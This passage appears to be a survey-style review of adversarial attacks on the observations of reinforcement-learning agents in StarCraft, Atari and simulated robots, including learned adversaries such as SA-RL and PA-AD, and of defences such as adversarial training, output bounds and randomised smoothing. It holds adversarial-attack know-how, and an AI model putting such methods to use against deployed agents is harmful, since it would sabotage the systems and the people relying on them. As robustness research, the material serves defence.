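The attack failed against only the weakest player, an agent trained with A3C on the riverbed map. To test whether A3C had protected it, the researchers trained a PPO agent for only a million steps, until it played about as badly. The PPO agent resisted the attack in much the same way. Both agents tended to choose the same action whatever small changes the adversary made to their input. An agent that mostly ignores what it observes is hard to mislead, but it also plays badly.

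### Misleading one unit in a StarCraft team

Other researchers have attacked agents that receive only numbers. They usually test these attacks in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where a separate agent controls each unit. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) altered the observations of one soldier in a team of five. Each observation consisted of 96 numbers between −1 and 1.

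The gradient sign method did poorly here. The team still won 28.7% of its games, whereas it won only 3.4% when the soldier acted at random. Pushing the soldier away from its best action was not enough, because the second-best action is often almost as good. The researchers split the problem in two:

1. They used reinforcement learning to find the actions by which this soldier would do its own team the most harm, treating the teammates as part of the environment.
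2. At each step, they searched for a change to the soldier's observation that would make it choose the harmful action.

The second step was difficult with short lists of meaningful numbers. Raising the soldier's reported health, for instance, tends to raise the scores of all its actions together, leaving their order unchanged. The attack therefore searched for pairs of numbers that could be changed together to raise the harmful action's score and lower the others. It started with small changes and tried larger ones if those failed.

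Altering one soldier's observations cut its team's win rate from about 99% to 0%. The soldier walked away from its team, hid until the battle was nearly lost, then returned and let the enemy kill it. The team's average reward fell from 20 to about 9.4, almost exactly the same as when the adversary controlled the soldier directly.

The changes to an observation added up to 8.3 on average, equivalent to moving four of the 96 numbers across their whole range, which is too large to call imperceptible. In the main experiment, Lin and colleagues treated all the numbers as continuous, including those that represent categories. They report that altering only those that really are continuous made no major difference, but give no figures.

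The result also depends on how fragile the team was. The team lost more than 96% of its games when a single soldier acted at random, so an adversary only had to make that soldier useless. A larger army might be less affected by losing one soldier.

### Larger teams and less access

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, tested bigger teams and let the adversary choose a different unit to mislead at every step. Their adversary does not have the victims' weights. It trains copies that imitate the victims' behaviour, then calculates the perturbations on the copies. These are the victims' win rates when the adversary attacks at every step:

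| Task | No attack | One unit, chosen at each step | One fixed unit | Random noise on every unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight marines against eight | 100% | 0% | 32% | 6% |
| Mixed teams of nine | 100% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Mixed teams of 24 | 100% | 22% | 43% | 16% |
| 27 marines against 30 | 94% | 28% | 47% | 23% |
| Football, three attackers against one defender | 100% | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| Football, counterattack | 100% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

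The "fixed unit" column uses the Toronto group's method, which has access to the network's weights. Choosing the right unit to mislead at each moment evidently helped the adversary more than that access did. Larger teams resisted better, as one would expect when the adversary misleads only one of 27 units at a time.

Most surprisingly, random noise (last column) did almost as much damage as the learned attack, and slightly more against the two largest teams, even though it requires no knowledge of the victims. In the weighted sum, random changes were harmless because each was tiny and thousands of them cancelled out. Here the random changes were two to three times as large as the learned ones and affected every unit at once.

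The learned attack was harder to detect than random noise. Chen and colleagues tested a detector that looks for units behaving oddly, using a standard score on which 1 means perfect detection. In the battle with 27 marines, the detector scored 0.91 against random noise and 0.36 against the learned attack. In the battle between teams of eight marines, it scored 0.86 against random noise and 0.59 against the learned attack.

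This adversary has more access than the term "black-box" might suggest. It learns which unit to mislead by playing whole battles with the victims, receiving the state of the entire battlefield and measuring the team's reward. An attacker who could only watch the team play would have less information to learn from.

In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) studied what an adversary can do without even recording the victims' actions. StarCraft teams win partly by having every unit shoot at the weakest enemy until it dies. An adversary who gives each unit slightly different values for the enemies' health may make them shoot at different targets, without needing to know how any of them decides.

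In the first version of this attack, the adversary records the team's observations and trains a network to predict each unit's observation from those of its teammates. It then looks for small changes to the observations that make these predictions as wrong as possible. When a team of ten marines faced eleven, and in one of the five-against-five battles, this attack was nearly as effective as one with full access to the agents' weights. On several tasks, observations from 1,000 steps of play were enough to train the network.

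In the second version, the attacker cannot read the observations. It adds a fixed pattern of +ε and −ε to each unit's data, choosing the patterns so that no two units' errors are related. Two patterns are unrelated in this sense if multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives zero, as with the four-input patterns + + + + and + − + −. The attack worked well in two simpler games, but in three of the six StarCraft battles it was hardly better than random noise.

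Andam and colleagues kept every altered number within the range the game allows. This rules out a health of 120%, but still allows a value halfway between two categories, or observations that contradict each other. An attack that works by making teammates disagree has no obvious counterpart for AlphaStar, where one network controlled every unit. The five copies of OpenAI Five's network would have been a more natural target.

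### False data in an agent's memory

Because AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had memory, a false observation could in principle affect their decisions long after their observations became accurate again, though the later, accurate observations could also correct the memory.

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four world-model agents, all variants of a well-known design called Dreamer. These agents learn to predict how their surroundings will change and do much of their training on imagined play. While acting, they keep a compact internal description of the situation and update it with each observation. The tasks were simulated robot control from camera images, not games.

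The table gives results for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four, on four of the tasks. The scores are shares of the maximum, averaged over five kinds of attack and over perturbation limits from 0 to 0.12.

| Frames attacked | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.52 |
| First half of the run | 0.71 |
| Second half of the run | 0.78 |
| Every second frame | 0.74 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.93 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.95 |

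Early attacks did more harm than late ones, although both covered the same number of frames. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to false information that stays in the agent's memory. The early attack may also leave the robot in a bad position, which would hurt an agent with no memory just as much. Clearing the memory at the halfway point would show which explanation is right, but Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test.

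The last two rows suggest that memory helps the agent at least as much as it hurts. Three accurate frames after each false one undid almost all the damage. The timed attack on Atari agents also covered a quarter of the steps, yet it did as much harm as a continuous attack. The agents and tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but a likely reason for the difference is that the Atari adversary chose when to attack, while this one attacked at fixed intervals.

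Three of the five kinds of attack did not target the agent's actions directly. One of these lowered the agent's estimate of its future reward, and it was the most damaging attack in 32 of 80 combinations of agent and task, more than any other kind. Of the two attacks that did target actions, making the agent's choice more random was the most damaging in 28 combinations, and pushing the agent away from its usual choice was the most damaging in 12. The reward estimate isn't used to choose actions during play, but it relies on the same internal representation as the part of the agent that chooses them, so a perturbation that disrupts one probably disrupts the other.

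World-model agents that play Atari games are vulnerable too. *WMAttack* (2026) automates the search for a good attack, trying different methods, size limits and numbers of gradient steps. The attack it selected cut a Dreamer agent's score by more than half in 14 of the 15 games reported. The median loss was about 76%, and the agent lost 97% of its score in both Boxing and Bank Heist.

The exception was Freeway, where the agent lost no points even though the attack changed about half of its actions. Either those actions did not matter, or the agent had no points to lose. The size limits ranged from 8 to 22, apparently on a brightness scale that runs to 255, so the changes were at least 30 times as large as the smallest ones that had worked in 2017. These figures therefore don't show that world-model agents are easier to fool than older ones.

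### Who could alter the data

Guo and colleagues, the Penn State group that trained an adversary against a StarCraft bot, consider attacks on observations impractical. When an agent plays on an online platform, its opponents have no control over the data it receives. An attacker might have to spend thousands of hours breaking into the platform to alter that data, with no guarantee of success. The group gives this as its reason for training opponents instead, which requires no break-in.

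The objection holds for AlphaStar's ladder games and OpenAI Five's public matches. Only staff at the companies involved, or someone who had broken into the companies' computers, could have changed the data. Anyone with that much access could have made the agent lose more easily by replacing its actions or sending it a blank observation. A carefully calculated perturbation is worth the effort only if the attacker wants the defeat to look natural or can reach only part of the data.

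The Toronto group relies on the second case, arguing that an attacker may be able to break into one machine in a distributed system but not all of them. The argument is reasonable for a fleet of robots, each with its own computer, but it fits OpenAI Five less well because one company ran all five copies.

Much of the research described as realistic reduces what the attacker has to know, which does not answer the objection. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2020) is a good example. The attacker has neither the network nor a copy of the game, so it eavesdrops on an Atari agent and trains a substitute on the data it collects. With only the frames, the substitute learns to predict the next frame. If the attacker also has the rewards, the substitute learns to estimate future reward, and if it has the actions, the substitute learns to imitate the agent.

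Perturbations calculated on these substitutes significantly lowered the scores of the real agents. But Inkawhich and colleagues assume that the attacker can change every frame on its way to the agent. Andam and colleagues say explicitly that their work covers how to generate perturbations, not how an adversary gains the ability to insert them.

The assumption that an attacker can alter an agent's observations is easier to accept outside games. Inkawhich and colleagues describe a vehicle that sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server, where an attacker might intercept it. Dabholkar and colleagues consider battlefield sensors that an enemy has compromised. In both cases, the data come from equipment in places the agent's owner does not fully control, whereas a game engine and the agent playing it can run on the same computer.

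The objection also does not apply to developers who attack their own agents, because they control the path from the game to the network. They can measure how badly an agent would play on false data without breaking into anything.

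## The strongest observation attack, and training to withstand it

The gradient sign method alters each observation separately, without accounting for later effects. An adversary that planned ahead would choose a whole series of false observations, and would let the agent do well for a while if that led to a bigger loss later. Researchers have defined the most damaging plan exactly, trained programs to approximate it, and built agents to withstand it. They ran these experiments on Atari agents, simulated robots and small test problems, not on AlphaStar or OpenAI Five.

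### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the problem as a state-adversarial decision process. Each step runs as follows:

1. The game is in a true state s.
2. The adversary picks an observation ŝ from a set B(s), which usually contains every observation whose inputs all lie within ε of their true values.
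3. The agent receives ŝ and chooses an action a with probability π(a | ŝ).
4. The game carries out the action in the true state s, pays the reward and moves on.

For a fixed policy π, let V(s) be the expected sum of future rewards from state s under the most damaging adversary. It satisfies

V(s) = min_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and R is the reward for that step. The policy depends on the false observation ŝ, while the rewards and the next state depend on the true state s. The adversary chooses ŝ to minimise the reward now plus everything that follows.

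### A two-state example

Suppose an agent stands in a field beside a pit, and γ is 0.9. In the field it has three actions:

| Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Dig | 1 | Field |
| Wait | 0 | Field |
| Grab the treasure at the edge | 2 | Pit |

In the pit, the agent loses 1 point at every step and can never leave, so V(pit) = −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10. If its observations are accurate, the agent always digs and collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points. But two false observations lie within ε of the field's true one, and the agent waits at one and grabs the treasure at the other.

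An adversary that minimizes only the agent's immediate reward makes it wait, because waiting gives the lowest one, 0. If the adversary does this at every step, the agent's total is 0. An adversary that plans further ahead makes the agent grab the treasure. This gives the agent the highest immediate reward available in the field, but its total is then 2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7.

The equation gives the same answer. With V(field) = −7, digging is worth 1 − 6.3 = −5.3, waiting is worth −6.3 and grabbing the treasure is worth −7, so the minimum is −7.

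### Why there may be no best defence

An ordinary decision problem has a policy that is best from every state and never needs to choose at random. Zhang and colleagues showed that both properties can fail once an adversary controls the observations. Their example has three states and two actions. In each state one action earns a point and the other earns nothing, and the adversary can make any state look like any other.

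With γ at 0.99, the normally optimal policy scores 100 without an attack and 0 under attack. A policy that chooses its action by coin toss ignores its observation, so it scores 50 in both cases. Always taking the first action scores 0 from one starting state, which is worse than the coin toss, and 100 from the other two. No memoryless policy is best from all three states.

Memory may help because it lets an agent compare an observation with earlier ones. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that an agent with memory can get more reward than any agent without it by detecting patterns in what the adversary shows it. The paper also gives the first algorithm for computing approximate equilibria between such an agent and its adversary. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both had memory, but neither was trained to look for signs of tampering.

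### Training the adversary by reinforcement learning

Solving the equation directly requires going through every state and every false observation, which is impossible for an Atari game. But once the agent's policy is frozen, the adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, like an opponent training against a frozen victim. The adversary receives the true state, its "action" is the observation it shows the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's.

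Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, built an attack on this idea, which later papers call SA-RL. A network outputs a change to each input, and software trims the changes to fit within ε. The adversary has to play many games with the victim and know the victim's rewards, but does not need its weights. SA-RL made two simulated robots run backwards, whereas earlier attacks had made them stop walking.

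One demonstration used a victim with no neural network. It moved around a small grid by looking up each move in a table, and it normally reached its target. An adversary who could shift its reported position by one cell made it walk into a trap repeatedly. The plan itself was vulnerable because it had been worked out for an agent that always knows where it is.

SA-RL has trouble with images. An Atari agent receives 28,224 input values per step, so the adversary has to learn that many changes at once, although the agent has at most 18 actions. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, therefore split the adversary into two parts, which they call the director and the actor. Against an agent that always takes its top-rated action, their method, PA-AD, works like this:

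1. The director receives the true state and picks the action it wants the agent to take.
2. The actor uses the agent's weights to search within ε for an observation that makes the agent choose that action.
3. The agent acts on the false observation, and the game advances from the true state.
4. The director receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed and learns from it.

Unlike the Toronto group's two-step attack on a StarCraft soldier, PA-AD trains its director with the actor in place, so the director learns which actions the actor can make the victim take.

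Sun and colleagues proved that PA-AD is the strongest possible adversary if its director and actor are both perfect. In practice they are imperfect, so an agent's score under PA-AD is only an upper limit on its true worst-case score.

### Why gradient attacks can make an agent look safe

Sun and colleagues compared PA-AD with several other attacks on undefended DQN agents. The table gives average scores over 1,000 games, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The three columns after "No attack" are gradient attacks with different aims.

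| Game | ε | No attack | Avoid the agent's favourite action | Cause the lowest-valued action | Change the policy most | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 88 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |

PA-AD cut the Boxing agent's score by four-fifths. A developer who tested the agent only by trying to change its policy as much as possible would have found almost no loss from observation changes of the same size. In Pong, PA-AD made the agent lose every point with changes of about a twentieth of one grey level in an 8-bit image.

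The gradient attacks fall short partly because changing the agent's action does not always harm it. An attack that aims for the lowest-valued action relies on the agent's own estimates of future reward, which may be wrong and which assume that the agent will play normally afterwards. All three attacks also treat each step separately, like the adversary who made the agent wait in the field.

A network's gradient can also be misleading or close to zero even when a harmful observation lies nearby. PA-AD's actor follows gradients, so it has the same weakness. SA-RL avoids this problem, but in these games it did little harm after the same number of training steps as PA-AD. A learned attack that fails may just need more training.

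### Penalising changes in action

In 2020 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the obvious defence of altering some of the agent's observations during training worked badly. A Pong agent trained with half its frames under attack still lost every point when attacked, and its score without an attack fell from 21 to 10.

Zhang and colleagues instead added a penalty to the training objective:

1. The agent plays normally, and the software records its observations.
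2. For each one, the software searches within ε for the altered observation that changes the policy most.
3. Training adds the size of that change, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the quantity it minimises.

For a DQN agent, the penalty depends on whether any perturbation within ε brings another action's estimated value close to the preferred action's. Once the preferred action leads by a set margin under every such perturbation, increasing the lead doesn't reduce the penalty further.

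This penalty comes with a guarantee. The most an agent can lose to the strongest adversary, from any starting state, is at most

2 [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] · R_max · D

where R_max is the largest possible reward in one step and D is the largest change in the policy anywhere within ε. The measure of change is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in the actions' probabilities.

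In practice this bound is very loose. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can earn at most 100 points, while the bound is about 19,800 × D, so it guarantees nothing unless D is below about 0.005. AlphaStar used a γ of 1, for which the formula gives no finite bound. Training lowers the penalty only on sampled observations, but the theorem requires D to be small everywhere.

### Training in alternation with a learned adversary

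Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper trains the agent and an SA-RL adversary in turns. The adversary learns against a frozen agent, then the agent learns against a frozen adversary, and the cycle repeats. The idea resembles the exploiters in AlphaStar's league, except that the adversary alters data instead of playing the game. Sun and colleagues did the same with PA-AD as the adversary. They tested the results on several robots, including Ant, a four-legged one with 111 inputs. With ε at 0.15 on normalised inputs, its average scores were:

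| Training | No attack | Change the policy most | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (PPO) | 5,687 | 1,759 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Penalty on changes in action | 4,292 | 4,662 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Alternation with SA-RL | 5,359 | 5,240 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Alternation with PA-AD | 5,469 | 5,328 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

The agent trained with the penalty scored higher under the gradient attack than without any attack, but PA-AD pushed its score far below zero. The agent trained against SA-RL also had a memory and the penalty, but PA-AD eliminated almost all of its score.

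The last agent did much better, but it was tested against the same kind of adversary it had trained against. It was also about as robust to SA-RL as the agent trained for that attack, so its robustness was not limited to PA-AD. Alternating training does not guarantee robustness to adversaries the agent has not trained against, and training a second agent roughly doubles the computation.

### Bounding the network's outputs

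A different approach calculates limits on what the network could output for any observation within ε of the true one. Suppose one unit of the network computes 2x₁ − 3x₂, the true inputs are 0.5 and 0.2, and ε is 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, so the unit's output must lie between 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 and 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. The software uses these ranges to calculate the ranges for the next layer, and repeats this until it reaches the network's final outputs.

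If the lowest possible score of the agent's preferred action is higher than the highest possible score of any other action, no perturbation within ε can change the agent's choice. This proof covers every attack up to that size, including those not yet invented.

The ranges are often much too wide, because the method treats related numbers as if they could vary independently. If two units both output x, their difference is always 0, but the method allows it to be anywhere from −2ε to 2ε. A network may therefore be robust without the software being able to prove it. Training with the bounds makes them tighter, and researchers have done this in several ways:

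- **SA-DQN**, the DQN version of the penalty on changes in action, can use the bounds in place of a gradient search.
- **RADIAL** minimises an upper limit on how bad the usual training loss could become under attack.
- **WocaR** uses the bounds to find which actions an adversary could cause, then trains an extra network to estimate the lowest future reward those actions could lead to.

A guarantee for each action is weaker than a guarantee for the score. In Pong, Zhang and colleagues proved that an attack could not change the agent's action in any frame of the test games, so it could not change the score either. If even one frame lacks a proof, an adversary may be able to lead the game into states the proofs don't cover. In 2020 the group considered it impossible to guarantee a score for most reinforcement learning tasks.

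The proof also covers only whether the action changes, not whether it was a good one, so an agent that never changed its action would always pass.

### Certified smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described for image classifiers in 2019, gives a guarantee without looking inside the network. The agent makes many copies of its observation, adds random noise to each and takes the action that wins the most votes. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning action gets a share p of the votes, no perturbation with a total length below

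σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Because the agent can only estimate p from a sample of votes, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

If σ is 0.01 and the winning action gets 90% of the votes, the guarantee covers any change of length up to about 0.0128. That allows a change of 0.0045 to every input at once in a task with eight inputs, but only 0.00008 per input in an Atari game with 28,224 inputs, which is about a fiftieth of a shade of grey. More noise widens the guarantee but makes it harder for the agent to tell what is happening. Certifying individual decisions also does not by itself certify a whole game.

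*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) combines these methods, using both a penalty on changes in action and a smoothness term during training. It then selects the version of the agent that scores best under attack, rather than the one with the best ordinary score.

### Results on two Atari games

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) compares these defences with its own method, CAR-DQN, which concentrates on the observations with the largest errors. A small average error is not enough for robustness, because harmful observations can be so rare that the agent almost never meets one by chance, yet so evenly spread that there is one within ε of every state.

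The paper tests each agent with two gradient attacks, one of which repeats the gradient step ten times. The table gives the lower of the two scores, averaged over 50 games. All four defended agents use bounds on the network's outputs.

| Training | BankHeist, no attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 5/255 | RoadRunner, no attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1,317 | 0 | 0 | 41,492 | 0 | 0 |
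| SA-DQN | 1,236 | 1,232 | 1,030 | 46,372 | 44,960 | 3,074 |
| RADIAL | 1,342 | 1,342 | 733 | 46,224 | 45,990 | 23,248 |
| WocaR | 1,315 | 1,312 | 1,041 | 43,686 | 45,636 | 6,538 |
| CAR-DQN | 1,350 | 1,347 | 1,191 | 49,398 | 47,526 | 15,592 |

When each pixel can change by one shade of grey, the defended agents lose almost none of their score, while the ordinary agent scores zero. At five shades, the defended agents still do fairly well in BankHeist but lose half their score or more in RoadRunner. No defence is best in both games.

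In RoadRunner, the defended agents also outscore the ordinary one when there is no attack, possibly because they trained for longer. They started from a finished ordinary agent, trained for 6 million steps, and continued for another 4.5 million.

These scores may be higher than the true worst case, because the paper did not test the Atari agents against PA-AD or another learned adversary. The proofs partly make up for this. At ε = 1/255, they cover 97% to 99% of BankHeist frames, depending on the agent. In RoadRunner, they cover 99% for RADIAL but only 76% for CAR-DQN, so a learned adversary would have more opportunities against CAR-DQN. It might also steer either agent into situations where fewer frames have a proof.

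Researchers have tested simulated robots against learned adversaries far more thoroughly. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tested each agent against 2,328 adversaries, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work. The training settings that produce the strongest adversary against one agent often produce a weak one against another, so an agent that has faced only a few adversaries may look robust because nobody found the settings that would produce a strong one.

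Andam and colleagues also propose Advis, a defence that needs less computation because it requires no extra games or networks. It estimates worst-case scores from games that the agent has already played without an attack. Advis uses the output bounds to calculate how far an adversary could lower the probability of each good action and raise that of each bad one, then reweights the recorded games accordingly. If an adversary could lower a good action's probability from 0.6 to 0.3, that step halves the game's weight. Advis was the most robust of the methods they compared.

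### The cost in ordinary play

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, measured what robustness can cost. They trained robots either normally or against the strongest adversary, then tested them with six attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD:

| Robot | ε | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, worst attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, worst attack |
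|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

Adversarial training lowered the ordinary score by between a third and almost three-quarters. It would raise the average score for Ant only if the adversary attacked more than about 44% of the time, and for HalfCheetah only above about 74%. It could still make sense at much lower attack rates if one failure would wreck an expensive robot.

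Li and colleagues argue that the conflict can be avoided if the adversary can make only changes that leave the best action the same. The policy that is best without an attack can then also be the best under one. This restriction rules out the three-state example, in which the adversary could make any state look like one where the opposite action is best.

They blame the training process instead. A very strong adversary creates many robust but mediocre policies that the agent cannot escape through small improvements. Their method, BARPO, adjusts the adversary's strength during training and scored better than plain adversarial training both with and without attacks.

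The agents that Sun and colleagues trained against PA-AD also suggest that much of the loss in score is avoidable. Their Ant agent scored 5,469 without an attack and 2,986 under PA-AD at the same ε. The two groups trained their agents and adversaries separately, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the difference is large.

### Attacks that leave the task possible

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the adversary's strength, but separately for each situation. Its example is an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. The agent could recover on open ground even if an adversary hid nearly everything from it, but the same attack on the bridge would make crossing virtually impossible, and the agent would learn nothing from falling off every time.

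The adversary used in training must leave the agent able to earn the worst-case reward plus a fraction α of the difference between normal and worst-case reward. Suppose the best possible score from some position is 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest attack. With α = 0.3, the adversary may use only attacks under which a well-adapted agent could still score at least 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 44. A network learns to estimate the reward an agent can still earn at each attack strength, and training uses those estimates to set the strength at every step.

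With intermediate values of α, this method produced agents that withstood a wide range of attack strengths, kept their ordinary performance, and did better than agents trained at one fixed strength or at random strengths. It would suit an agent that sometimes faces tampering, but it does not prepare one for an adversary who waits until the bridge to attack at full strength.

### Defences added after training

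Some defences avoid retraining by cleaning up the observation before it reaches a trained agent. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, tested several of these in 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence. The tasks were landing a spacecraft and driving on a highway. The table shows agents trained with the SAC algorithm under a repeated gradient attack. Each figure is the average score over values of ε from 0 to 0.05, as a share of the unattacked score.

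| Defence | Spacecraft | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Average the last three observations | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Add random noise | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Round values to 4 bits | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| Clip unusual values | −0.85 | 0.30 |
| Replace suspicious observations | −0.63 | 0.17 |

In the highway task, the attack did no harm, but replacing suspicious observations with older ones cut the score by more than four-fifths. Both tasks involve fast movement, so a sudden change in the observations is often real, and an agent that receives an old observation reacts too late.

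Mohan and colleagues single out averaging as consistently strong. That holds for the spacecraft, but averaging nearly halved the SAC agent's score on the highway. The noise defence has no certificate because it adds noise only once and takes no vote. All the attacks used gradients, and a learned adversary might have lowered the undefended highway score as well.

*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies an agent that accounts for possible tampering whenever it acts. The agent keeps a list of the possible true states, given its observations and actions so far, and chooses the action with the best worst-case value over that list. Suppose the true state could be X or Y. Going left is worth 10 in X and −5 in Y, while going right is worth 4 in X and 3 in Y. The agent goes right, because the worst outcome is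 then 3 rather than −5. If a later observation rules out Y, it goes left.

The original version of this method also uses the same pessimism in training. Venkatesh and colleagues tested the effects of the two uses separately on two grid tasks and on CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. Most of the protection came from using the cautious rule during play. Pessimistic training added a smaller gain on one of the grids. Agents that trained on attacked observations but then acted normally did about as well as ordinary agents.

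The rule makes every decision slower, and on one of the grids it was too cautious when there was no attack. It also needs a way to work out which states are possible. On the second grid and CartPole, the researchers supplied the exact rules of movement. In StarCraft, the possible states would include everything the opponent might be doing in the fog of war, which is too much to search exactly.

### Whether small changes describe a threat in StarCraft or Dota 2

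Zhang and colleagues (2020) had in mind sensor noise, measurement error and tampering with data in transit. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, likewise justify the size limit by citing sensor errors and uncertain state estimates. A robot's position sensor is slightly wrong most of the time, so a limit of ε can represent its accuracy.

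The game engine gave AlphaStar and OpenAI Five exact values for quantities such as a unit's health, so there was no sensor error for ε to represent. ε could only represent a limit on tampering. An adversary would keep the changes small only to avoid detection, and a detector that uses the game's rules would not measure distance this way. For unit types and many whole-number quantities, an ε of 0.1 allows no believable change, because the game could never produce the values in between.

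A tiny change in an observation can also matter a great deal. One point of health can separate a living unit from a dead one, and a soldier just inside an enemy's range needs a different order from one just outside it. Penalizing changes in action would teach the agent to treat such cases alike. Li and colleagues' argument for a policy that is best both with and without attacks does not cover these cases either, because the best action differs between the two states.

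A separate limit for each kind of data would be more realistic. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) works towards this for continuous control tasks by replacing the single ε with sets that allow inputs to change by different amounts. For StarCraft, such a set could let positions shift slightly, keep unit types fixed and require the unit list to agree with the map.

Small limits make more sense for agents that play from images, such as the Street Fighter agents, particularly if the images come from a camera pointed at a screen. They also help a developer check that an agent's decision does not change when a distant unit moves by a fraction of a cell.

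When StarCraft and Dota 2 agents receive false or incomplete information, whole facts are usually wrong or missing. A StarCraft player can create hallucinated units, which look real to the enemy, and OpenAI Five's observations left out the shrapnel zones for a time. A test for such agents could add, delete or delay entire entries in the unit list and compare the agent's score with that of a human player who receives the same faulty information.
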